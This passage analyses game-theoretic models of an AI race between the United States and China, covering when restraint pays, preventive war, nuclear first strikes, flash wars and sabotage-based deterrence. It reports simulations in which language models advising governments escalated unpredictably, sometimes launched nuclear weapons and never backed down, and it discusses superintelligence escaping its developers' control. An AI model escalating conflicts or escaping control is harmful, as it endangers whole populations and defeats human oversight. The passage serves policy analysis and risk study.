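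Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with older races. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and would have hundreds by 1959. The United States rushed to catch up, and in 1961 it learned that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. That is a good example of a false belief starting a race, though a bigger arsenal is not the same as a less careful one. The atomic bomb fits the model better. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ran from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published their results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast the remaining work accurately, and it later went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. (Teller's colleagues had calculated that this was improbable.)

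Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose, which suggests that the race was not the only cause of the risk-taking.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, two states would race even if each could count on the other to hold back. In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each state prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so, and otherwise prefers to race. A treaty between states in a prisoner's dilemma therefore needs penalties large enough to make them prefer holding back, whereas in a trust dilemma each state mainly needs to be confident that the other is complying.

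Catalini and colleagues arrive at a prisoner's dilemma by assuming that each country wants its own AI capability to be high and its rival's to be low, much like the relative-gains formula in the previous section. In their model, safety only slows a country down, so both countries cut it to the minimum. They leave the danger of misaligned AI out of the formula because, they argue, defeat by a rival is an immediate risk and misalignment a later one. Some officials may think this way, but leaving out that danger also builds the model's conclusion into its assumptions.

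A report for RAND, an American policy research organization, allows for both games. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume that exactly one of two countries will develop AGI and that each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The country that develops AGI gets A and the other gets B. If only one country accelerates, the other's chance of developing AGI falls from one half to x. If one or both countries accelerate, each loses c, which represents the harm from misuse, war and loss of control.

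Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B) and lowers it by c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c, and a trust dilemma (which they call a coordination game) if it is smaller. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain is 2.

| One country's payoff | If c = 1 | If c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | 7 | 5 |
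| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 3 | 1 |

With c = 1, a country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. With c = 3, it does better by keeping to the baseline if its rival does too. In both cases, it should accelerate if its rival does, because the cost c then applies whether or not it accelerates, and holding back only makes it more likely to come second.

In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 blog post, a philosophy teacher separates the chance of disaster from its severity. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. The winner of a race gets W and the loser gets −W, unless the winner loses control, in which case both get a much worse payoff. Building alone is a bad bet if the chance of losing control is above 1/(1 + r), where r is how many times worse the disaster is than winning is good. That threshold is 50 percent if the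 disaster is only as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The teacher notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance at 10 percent or more.

The post replies to people who think restraint is hopeless. One of them, Hunter Ash, argues that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent in AI. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, and can fire back if attacked. But on the pessimists' own view, building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act, so a country that holds back while its rival secretly succeeds has nothing to retaliate with. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner similarly expects treaties to be unstable, because breaking out would be easy and the reward enormous.

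According to the post, the fear of losing never turns a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, because the threshold between the two does not depend on how bad losing is. This is correct, but the fear does raise how confident each side must be that the other will hold back. Suppose the chance of losing control is 20 percent and disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. With the post's payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 44 percent likely to do the same. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, that figure rises to 62 percent. Ash and Aschenbrenner are therefore right to worry about secret projects, even if they are wrong about which game the countries are playing.

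*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence are reasons to avoid one. People who want the United States to race, it says, assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. But a system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its own developer's survival if it escaped control. The advantage would be decisive only if the system's capabilities grew extremely fast, which is when theorists expect control to be hardest. The paper adds that rivals might attack the project before it was finished, and that whoever ran it could overpower their own country's democracy.

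They conclude that rational states would hold back if they trusted each other to do so. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race, while a side that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With those numbers, a state should cooperate if it sees at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will, so checks on compliance could be far from perfect. That threshold depends heavily on the payoff for mutual cooperation. If it were 3 instead of 10, a state would need to see at least a 50% chance that its rival would cooperate.

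*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a second RAND paper, starts with a simple game and adds complications in turn. The game is a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but both choose to sabotage each other. AGI "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of a preemptive strike each make the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology.

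These authors largely agree that a high enough shared risk can make restraint worthwhile, and several of their models also imply that a state should race if its rival does. Much of their remaining disagreement is about what would happen if both held back. Katzke and Futerman assume that nobody would build superintelligence and both states would survive. In that case, a state that cares mostly about survival would gain little by winning, so a modest chance of losing control is reason enough not to race. But if restraint only slowed both countries down, one would still build superintelligence first, and the other would face the consequences.

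### How bad a loss of control would have to be

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how harmful a loss of control has to be before two states stop racing toward superintelligence. Each state either races or pauses. The paper calls pausing a moratorium, but a pausing state can still win in the model, so "developing with maximum caution" would describe it better.

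The model uses these quantities:

- P is a state's chance of winning if both make the same choice. It is one half when they are equally capable.
- W is the winner's advantage. A state gets 1 for a safe win and 1 − W if its rival wins safely, so W = 1 means that the loser gets nothing.
- C is the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence to each state, as a multiple of the value of a safe win.
- s is the chance that a winner who raced keeps control. The paper uses 0.85, a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. A winner who paused always keeps control.
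- σ measures uncertainty. The smaller it is, the more reliably the more capable state wins. (It is the inverse of Emery-Xu's m.)
- B = (1 − s)/σ is the boost from racing. A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by exp(B).

With s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1, B is 1.5, and racing alone multiplies a state's odds of winning by about 4.5. If two equal states both pause, each wins half the time. If only one races, it wins 82 percent of the time and the other wins 18 percent.

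With W = 1, if the rival pauses, pausing is worth 0.5 and racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). These are equal when C is about 1.6, and below that a state races even against a cautious rival. If the rival races, racing is worth 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.15C, because the state wins half the time and about one race in seven ends in catastrophe whoever wins. Pausing is worth 0.18 − 0.82 × 0.15C, because the state is less likely to win, but there is no catastrophe if it does. These are equal when C is about 8.9.

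In general, a state should pause in response to a pause if C is at least

W/(1 − s) × (1 − exp(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1

and should pause even in response to racing if C is at least

sW/(1 − s) × (exp(B) − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

Under these formulas, two equal states both race if C is below the first threshold and both pause if it is above the second. Between the thresholds, either outcome is stable, and which one occurs depends on whether the states trust each other.

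| Two equally capable states | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1, 15% risk | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| W = 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 5% risk | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 30% risk | 0.6 | 21.3 |

(Each row after the first changes only the quantity named.) Restraint is easier when winning brings a smaller advantage, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubts that the winner could dominate everyone else matter somewhat in practice. More uncertainty also helps, because neither side can be sure that cutting corners will benefit it.

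The last two rows test the assumed 15 percent risk. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Those researchers were judging AI in general, but the model needs the extra risk from racing compared with pausing, which nobody has measured. Raising the risk to 30 percent lowers the first threshold but more than doubles the second, because the model treats any safety a state gives up as speed gained, which makes a riskier racer harder to beat. A state that paused alone would then win less than 5 percent of the time, so in this model the outcome depends more on trust as racing becomes more dangerous.

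C measures how much worse a disaster is than a safe defeat. With W = 1, a safe defeat is worth 0, so C = 0 means that a government considers extinction no worse than domination by its rival. With σ = 0.1, such a government races even against a cautious equal, unless racing carries a risk of catastrophe above about 50 percent. In Armstrong's and Emery-Xu's models, disaster is never worse than a safe defeat, which helps explain why their states take such large risks. A threshold of 1.6 means that losing control must be worse than being dominated by 1.6 times the difference between dominating and being dominated. Most people would probably say that extinction is easily that bad. It is less clear that a government would agree, particularly if it imagines a loss of control as a severe but survivable accident.

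#### When one state is ahead

If one state has a lead of 0.2, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, it wins 88 percent of the time when both make the same choice. Both states race when C is below about 1.4. Between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races, since racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. Above 3.6, both pause, and this doesn't require trust because the leader would pause whatever the laggard did. A clear lead can thus make restraint more stable than equality does, as long as the leader uses the lead to be careful.

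A laggard's behavior also depends on hostility. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that the laggard does not use a risky technology until it has caught up if the two sides are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. The leader may also be able to persuade the laggard to hold back. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

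The United States and China are hard to place on this scale because nobody knows how a lead of six to nine months affects the chance of winning. If the lead is worth about as much as the 0.2 in the example, American caution would be rational over a wide range of costs, and the danger would come mainly from a Chinese attempt to overtake. If AI progress is fast enough for luck or a single breakthrough to cancel the lead, the two countries are closer to the equal case.

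Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly recognize the danger of losing control. They cite polls, open letters, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety and the government safety institutes that followed. But Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and much of American AI policy since then has focused on winning the race. Public concern seems to have grown more steadily. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, 64 percent of Americans said superintelligence should not be developed until developers could show that it was safe and controllable.

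### If the other side will not stop

The least hopeful model concerns the end of a race, when both sides could deploy AGI and each expects the other to do so. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, compares going first with going second. Let V be the value of a safe AGI, I the cost of deploying it, D the damage from a catastrophe and π the chance that the system is safe. If the winner takes everything, going first is worth πV − (1 − π)D − I, and going second is worth −(1 − π)D. The expected damage, (1 − π)D, is the same in both cases, so a country deploys whenever V exceeds I/π, however large D is.

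Deployment is worthwhile in itself only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. With I = 1, π = 0.8 and D = 10, that threshold is 3.75, but a country deploys once V reaches 1.25. If D is 100, the threshold rises to 26.25, and the country still deploys at 1.25. Tan calls the range between the two values the "suicide region", and a greater catastrophe widens it without making any country more careful.

The cancellation holds only if one country's decision not to deploy means the other will deploy an equally dangerous system, which is a strong assumption. If there is a fair chance that both would wait, waiting brings more safety research and a higher π, and D matters again. Tan accepts that Abraham and colleagues' cooperative outcome could hold before a race begins, but is describing a race already under way. In Roussel's model, the harm from a catastrophe still affects a cautious state's choice when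 its rival is racing, because the cautious state might win and prevent it. Fear of disaster can therefore restrain a state in the middle of a race only if its own caution would make the world safer, which it would not if the rival is certain to go ahead.

Tan also considers the case where each country thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. A country then has an additional reason to go first, equal to D times the gap it sees between its own chance of success and its rival's. If it puts its own chance at 85 percent and its rival's at 80 percent, and D is 100, this "saviour premium" is 5, five times the cost of deploying in the example above. Fear of disaster then makes a country race harder. Both rivals can reason this way, although at most one can be right. Tan finds the same reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

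### Assumptions that could change the answer

Mistaken beliefs are a problem for nearly all of these models. In the simpler ones, both players agree on the payoffs, so each government knows whether its rival sees a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. American officials cannot be sure how seriously Beijing takes the danger of losing control of AI, and if they think it takes the danger lightly, they have reason to expect it to race. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a state that cares about disasters will cut its safety effort when its rival cares less. If each government underestimates the other's concern, they could race even though both would have preferred to stop.

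Most of the models also have each side choose once, but governments and companies can change course every few months. This ought to help cooperation, because a state can answer cheating by speeding up. Abraham and colleagues model repeated choices with a fixed chance of AGI arriving in each round. If accelerating alone would bring a net gain of 1 when AGI arrives, and both countries have fixed their pace in advance, a 10 percent chance of AGI per round means cooperation survives only if the baseline pace earns at least 0.11 more than accelerating in each round without AGI. At a 50 percent chance, it has to earn at least 1 more. Cooperation therefore becomes harder as AGI gets closer. It may be hard earlier too, because companies that release better models sooner tend to earn more, whereas cooperation requires the slower pace to earn more. Root's finding that repeated play makes competition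 worse is another reason not to count on cooperation.

Each country has several companies racing each other, so treating it as a single player is misleading. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, going from two open competitors to five raises the chance of disaster from 42 to 67 percent when μ = 2 and e = 1. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would not by itself stop companies in the same country from cutting corners on safety to beat one another. The governments would also have to regulate their own companies, and politicians who face an election may not want to wait for the benefits.

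Several models assume that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that if the loser's system can cause one too, both states put less effort into safety, because each bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that the same change could help, because a state may prefer to stay out even when its rival races if a second dangerous project adds to the risk. The results differ partly because the states in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model never regard a disaster as worse than losing 1 unit of value, while in the post it can be many times worse.

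In all the models, going faster is more dangerous by assumption. This seems reasonable for loss of control, since less time means less testing, but some people dispute it for international security as a whole. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps makes a case that accelerating AGI could make relations between the powers more stable. If so, the cost c in the RAND model would be smaller, because it includes the risk of war as well as the risk of losing control.

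### Evidence from companies, games and experiments

Real-world evidence that racing reduces safety work is suggestive at best. Tan points to OpenAI, which disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024 after both the team's leaders resigned. The team had worked on controlling much more capable systems. Safety researchers who left leading labs that year complained that release schedules were taking priority. This fits the theory, but it concerns competition between companies and does not show how much safety work OpenAI would have done without competitors.

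*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which participants play governments and AI companies over several imagined years. The facilitators found that races were destabilizing and that players often made international agreements but had trouble keeping them robust. These are impressions from sessions without a control group, so they cannot show how much racing reduced safety or how often it would do so outside the game. They do suggest that players can both race and reach agreements in the same contest, which a single choice between "cooperate" and "defect" cannot represent.

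Laboratory experiments are better controlled but less like AI competition between great powers. The economists Russell Cooper, Douglas DeJong, Robert Forsythe and Thomas Ross tested a simple trust dilemma in *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992). A player who made the safe choice earned 800 points whatever the partner did. The cooperative choice earned 1,000 points if the partner also made it, and nothing otherwise. Without communication, pairs in the later rounds almost never cooperated, although both players would have gained. When one player could first make a non-binding announcement of what they intended to do, about half the pairs cooperated. When both could, about nine in ten did.

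That result suggests that cooperation can fail even if the AI race is a trust dilemma. It is also somewhat encouraging, because talk alone solved most of the problem, even though players had to be at least 80 percent sure their partners would cooperate before cooperating made sense. Katzke and Futerman's payoffs require only about 11 percent. But the players also knew exactly what the payoffs were and that their partners had the same ones. Two governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is, or suspect each other of hiding a project, would have less reason to believe each other's announcements.

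## How a lead in AI affects the risk of war

Most of the models in the previous section count the danger of war as part of a single overall harm from racing, or leave it out. But war between the United States and China could start in several ways, and a measure that guards against one may make another more likely. A country that is falling behind might attack while it still has a chance of winning, or a government might lose confidence in its nuclear forces. Automated systems might turn an incident into a war before anyone could intervene. Leaders might also enter a crisis mistaken about which side is stronger.

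### Fighting now for fear of being weaker later

In 1914 German generals expected Russia to finish rearming by about 1917, and some wanted to fight before then. Political scientists call this preventive war. War destroys things of value, so there should be some division of the spoils that both sides prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon explained that they may be unable to agree on one because of a commitment problem. The rising state would gladly promise to stay generous once it is stronger, but nothing would force it to keep the promise.

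Suppose two states dispute a territory that yields 1 unit a year. Each values next year's unit at 0.9 of this year's, so owning the territory forever is worth 10 units. A war would settle ownership for good, but the declining state would lose 2 units by fighting it. That state has a 50 percent chance of winning this year, so fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 units to it.

By next year, the rival's chance of winning will be 60 percent. War will then be worth only 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2 to the declining state, and the rival will have no reason to offer it more. The most the rival can offer for peace is therefore the whole territory this year, worth 1, plus a settlement worth 2 next year, or 1.8 today. The total of 2.8 is less than the declining state expects from war now, so it attacks. Both sides would do better if the rival could commit to handing over a third of the income every year, but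 it can't.

In general, Fearon showed that the declining state prefers war now if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, δ is the weight on next year, and c is the cost of war to the declining state. In the example, the left side is 0.04 and the right side 0.02. (The formula assumes that the declining state could still gain something by fighting later. If it could not, it gets nothing after the first year, as in the last two rows of the table.)

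| Rival's chance of winning next year | Cost of war | Value of fighting now | Value of keeping the peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 2 | 3 | 3.25 |
| 60% | 2 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 100% | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 100% | 5 | 0 | 1 |

Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) generalized the result. Preventive war requires a shift in power that is large and fast compared with what the two sides save by staying at peace. If the rival in the example gained one point a year for ten years, the declining state would never attack, because each year's concession would make up for that year's loss. AI is worrying here mainly because it might compress a shift that used to take decades into a year or two.

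The table's last row is reassuring. If a war would do enough damage, a state should not start it even if the state is certain to lose later, and a nuclear war would destroy far more than almost any territory is worth. But leaders who expect the loser of an AI race to lose its independence have much more at stake, so the damage from war looks smaller in comparison. They might also hope to limit that damage. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state could try to stop a rival's superintelligence project with a limited attack, using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons. In their view, such a project avoids this danger only if rivals do not grasp its importance, do not know about it, or think they can still win.

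The historical evidence for this route is mixed. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. None of the three targets had nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear program before its first test in 1964, and the Soviet Union considered it in 1969, when China had a few bombs. Neither went ahead. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), found that states were more likely to attack or consider attacking a nuclear program if they had already fought the country running it. Their data cover only targets without nuclear weapons, so they are a weak guide to what China or the United States would do.

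Chinese leaders may also have little desire to attack. In Perry World House's collection of essays, the RAND analyst Karl Mueller suggests that they might be content to follow closely, let American companies do the expensive pioneering, and then put the technology to better use. An attack on American labs would destroy the research they hoped to copy.

Cooperation weakens the motive for preventive war if it makes the shift in power smaller or slower, or if it gives the lagging side a share of the benefits that the leader cannot easily take back. It strengthens the motive if the leader learns more from the joint work than the lagging side does.

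### Finding submarines and stopping missiles

Nuclear weapons are a strong deterrent only if they can survive an attack. If AI let a rival find a country's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or shoot down any missiles that survived an attack, that country might no longer be able to retaliate. In a crisis, its leaders would be tempted to fire their missiles before losing them. In calmer times, they would probably build more missiles, keep them on higher alert, or let junior officers launch them.

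Fearon considers a successful disarming strike unlikely in a chapter of the Perry World House collection. The strike would have to destroy submarines, trucks, bombers and hidden stores of weapons almost simultaneously. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 100 is only 37 percent. Raising it to 90 percent would take a 99.9 percent chance against each launcher, and the attacker would have to trust that figure without being able to test the system under real conditions.

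The defender can also make the task harder. Cheap decoys multiply the number of targets. Fearon cites Edward Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which argues that combining signals from many sensors to pick out the real weapons may be impossible for any computer if the defender is good at deception. If AI made the oceans transparent, a country could put missile submarines in a large lake, such as Lake Superior or Lake Qinghai, out of reach of the ships and aircraft that hunt them at sea. Hackers might disable the command network for a while, but the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the defender restored the network. Governments can also keep the most important systems physically disconnected from other networks.

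Missile defense has similar problems. An attacker can use missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle a bomb into a port instead. Russia has already responded to American missile defenses by developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that bypasses them by traveling underwater.

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press are less confident than Fearon that weapons can stay hidden. They argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that accurate weapons and better sensors were already making nuclear forces easier to destroy. China also has fewer warheads to lose than the United States. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had about 600 in 2025, compared with about 3,700 in the American stockpile. Fearon's argument is stronger against the claim that AI will make a first strike reliable than against the claim that it will improve the odds of success. If AI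 made a first strike reckless rather than hopeless, a sensible government still would not attack, but the other side could become frightened enough to take dangerous precautions.

Fearon also denies that wealth or better conventional weapons would let the country leading in AI conquer a nuclear power, since North Korea deters the United States with a much smaller economy. The stronger side usually wins a conventional war. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may outbid the stronger one. A more limited war is still possible, and Fearon accepts that better AI targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

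The two governments could reduce the fear of a first strike by limiting missile defenses or agreeing not to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems. Joint research on sensors or on tracking moving objects would be a poor choice, because the same methods help find submarines and launchers.

### Decisions made too fast or on bad advice

In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would involve many more and reported the warning as a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered it. An AI system in Petrov's place might act on such a warning, or a human officer might trust the system's advice too much to question it.

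In the Perry World House collection, Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, describes a possible "flash war" in which automated systems on each side respond to the other's moves and cause serious damage before anyone understands what is happening. He compares this to the American stock market crash of May 2010, when automated trading helped drive prices down by nearly a tenth within minutes. The market recovered most of the loss the same day, and exchanges canceled many of the trades, but a missile strike could not be reversed in this way.

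A race makes each side more likely to hand military decisions to AI, because it fears that keeping humans involved will make its forces too slow. Even leaders who kept the 2024 promise of human control over nuclear weapons could depend on AI for the warnings and options they receive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points to the Soviet "dead hand", a system for launching a retaliatory strike if the leadership had been killed, as a precedent that a weaker nuclear state might follow. It also warns that adversaries can manipulate AI systems with carefully chosen inputs.

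Experiments give some idea of what such advice might look like. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), had five language models play the governments of eight imaginary countries. All five sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases some launched nuclear weapons. Kenneth Payne ran simulated nuclear crises with newer models, including GPT-5.2, for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). All-out nuclear attacks were rare, but the taboo against nuclear weapons did little to restrain the models, and none ever gave way or withdrew. The results of these games depend on the instructions and the available moves. They are a good reason to test any system that advises commanders, but they do not show how likely war is.

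AI might also make leaders better informed. Kreps suggests in another chapter of the Perry World House collection that rival governments could use AI to simulate the effects of a blockade or sanctions. If their simulations broadly agreed, the governments would be less likely to misread each other. Fearon doubts that anyone could tell whether such forecasts were good, because great-power crises are too rare and too different from one another to provide much test data. That seems right for predictions of war itself, but AI could still help with narrower questions whose answers people can check, such as whether a satellite image shows a missile or a truck.

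Cooperation is easiest to justify here because neither side gains if the other responds to a false alarm. Governments could share what they know about how military AI fails and agree on what each will do when it does. Brundage warns that existing hotlines may be too slow for a flash war unless governments prepare in advance. Governments would still have to be careful about which details they share, because an adversary who knows exactly what confuses a warning system can confuse it on purpose.

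### Misjudging who is ahead

Bargaining can also fail because each side overrates its own chances of winning, according to Fearon's 1995 article. Suppose a prize is worth 1 and a war over it would cost each side 0.1. If both sides put their chance of winning at 50 percent, each expects to gain 0.4 from fighting, so they can easily agree to split the prize. If both put it at 65 percent, each demands at least 0.55, and the two demands add up to 1.1, which is more than the prize is worth.

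AI makes it easier to misjudge a rival's relative strength because nobody can count AI the way they count missiles. A government that relied on easy benchmarks would see a near tie, while one that relied on the hardest tests would see a large American lead. Neither kind of test measures how much AI improves a navy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that an opponent could secretly compromise a country's forces through cyberattacks. That country might then stand firm in a crisis when it would have backed down had it known.

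Fearon sees some benefit in the same uncertainty. If commanders on both sides suspect that hackers have penetrated their systems, they may hesitate to start any complicated operation. This works only if both sides have doubts. A country that believed it had cleaned its own networks and penetrated its rival's would be bolder.

False optimism is unlikely to cause a deliberate nuclear war because the damage would be so great. In the example, two sides that are both certain of victory can still agree to split the prize equally once war would do each of them damage worth half of it. A misjudged lead is more likely to cause a limited clash that escalates, or to make the side that is behind attack because it overestimates how fast it is weakening. Kreps points to the early Cold War, when American and Soviet leaders were deeply uncertain about each other and went through crises in Berlin, Korea and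 Cuba. That fits the theory, but the superpowers also had many disputes that could also have caused these crises.

### Deterring a bid for dominance with sabotage

In 2025, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed a way to discourage any country from trying to win the AI race outright. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Their paper, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, argues that a race for dominance through AI endangers every state. In their view, the leader's rivals have reason to sabotage its project because they would be in danger if it lost control of superintelligence and under its power if it kept control, and a government that expects sabotage has less reason to start such a project.

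Sabotage could start with hackers quietly spoiling a training run. The most severe form, according to Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, would be physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the great powers already face this threat from one another, whether they acknowledge it or not. If the threat deters every country from a sudden bid for dominance, the balance of power does not shift abruptly, and the motive for preventive war largely disappears.

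Critics doubt that governments could learn enough about a rival's AI progress to make the threat work. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that this intelligence would rarely be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Satellites can spot a large data center, but they cannot show whether it is training a dangerous model or serving customers. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that projects on this scale need too many chips and people to stay secret, and that spies can read what researchers write to each other. AI companies' weak computer security supports the claim about spying. But their system then depends on those companies remaining easy to spy on, which would also make it easier for criminals and terrorists to steal the models.

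States would also have difficulty knowing when to act. Mazarr, who works at RAND, expects superintelligence to emerge through a thousand small steps, in some fields long before others, so no single step would justify an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a line at the point where AI systems do AI research without human direction. That is clearer than "superintelligence", but companies may also cross it gradually. Mazarr also sees no sign that Washington or Beijing is considering preventive attacks.

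The most serious worry is escalation. According to Mazarr, either country would need nuclear weapons to hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory. A government that feared sabotage might also hurry to finish its AI work before its rival could act. Suspicion would grow on both sides, and Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned earlier that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr also rejects the comparison with Cold War deterrence, which kept the peace because neither superpower could gain from striking first, whereas MAIM requires both to be ready to do so.

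Hendrycks and colleagues reply that states can escalate gradually, starting with covert cyberattacks, and can build data centers far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. They also want the powers to agree on what would provoke an attack and to let each other verify that no one is doing it. In a later reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue that deterrence is still better than the alternatives.

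Starting with quiet sabotage reduces the risk of war but makes the threat less clear. If a training run fails and the engineers blame a bug, their government won't take the failure as a warning to stop. If they suspect sabotage, they may not be able to prove who was responsible. Threatening to respond in kind might not deter sabotage either, because a state that is losing the race would welcome a setback to both sides' AI projects. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) seems more convincing as an account of what a frightened government might do than as a stable arrangement, at least until the powers have agreed on thresholds and inspections. But governments that could agree on those might also be able to agree to limit the race, which would reduce their need for sabotage.

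Hatz describes a 2022 proposal by Seth Baum and colleagues in which states deter attacks on essential AI infrastructure by threatening to retaliate, rather than threatening such attacks themselves. Rival AI powers could then coexist because neither would dare attack the other's data centers. This would protect reckless AI projects as much as responsible ones.

### Making a rival's lead survivable

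*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to get through the arrival of AGI safely, whoever develops it first. The name echoes Cold War plans to "ride out" a nuclear attack and retaliate afterward, rather than fire on warning. The paper recommends making the American AI industry harder to cripple and developing ways to counter an adversary's new AI weapons quickly. The strategy is not meant to win the race to AGI or slow it down.

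In the example of the disputed territory, this would lower p₂. A state that can absorb or counter whatever its rival develops does not expect to weaken much, so it has less reason to attack today. The same preparations make an attack on its own labs less likely to succeed. They also don't require anyone to judge when a rival is getting too close, as the threat of sabotage does.

Rideout depends on countermeasures arriving in time. New military equipment usually takes years to develop and buy, so if a rival's AI went from useful to overwhelming in a few months, preparation might do little more than delay defeat. The strategy is strongest if Mazarr is right that AI will advance gradually, or if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence will survive. It is also expensive. Mueller notes in the Perry World House collection that governments pay for most protection in advance, attackers can choose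 whichever weak point remains, and private companies may resist measures that slow them down.

In that earlier chapter, Mueller divided the ways to prevent an attack into protecting the targets, threatening to retaliate, and reassuring the rival so that it has less reason to attack. Rideout relies mainly on protection. Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, called Resilient Equilibrium, adds more reassurance, including formal American and Chinese commitments not to attack each other's AI projects. These approaches can conflict. When a country hardens its data centers, it becomes harder to attack, but its rival loses the reassurance of being able to stop it.

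To keep more options open, a later RAND strategy called "Freedom of Action" would have the United States prepare both to secure an advantage over its rivals and to verify agreements with them, as reported in *Import AI 473* (Clark 2026). This is sensible while nobody knows how fast AI will advance. But Beijing could easily see preparations to secure an advantage as proof that Washington is not serious about verifying agreements.

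In the Perry World House collection, Kreps and Brundage disagree partly because they expect AI to advance at different speeds. Kreps assumes AGI is 15 to 30 years away and sees the long wait as the danger because governments would spend it guessing about each other. Brundage predicted in 2025 that computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, and thinks this pace leaves too little time for safety or diplomacy. Progress since then has been much closer to Brundage's forecast.

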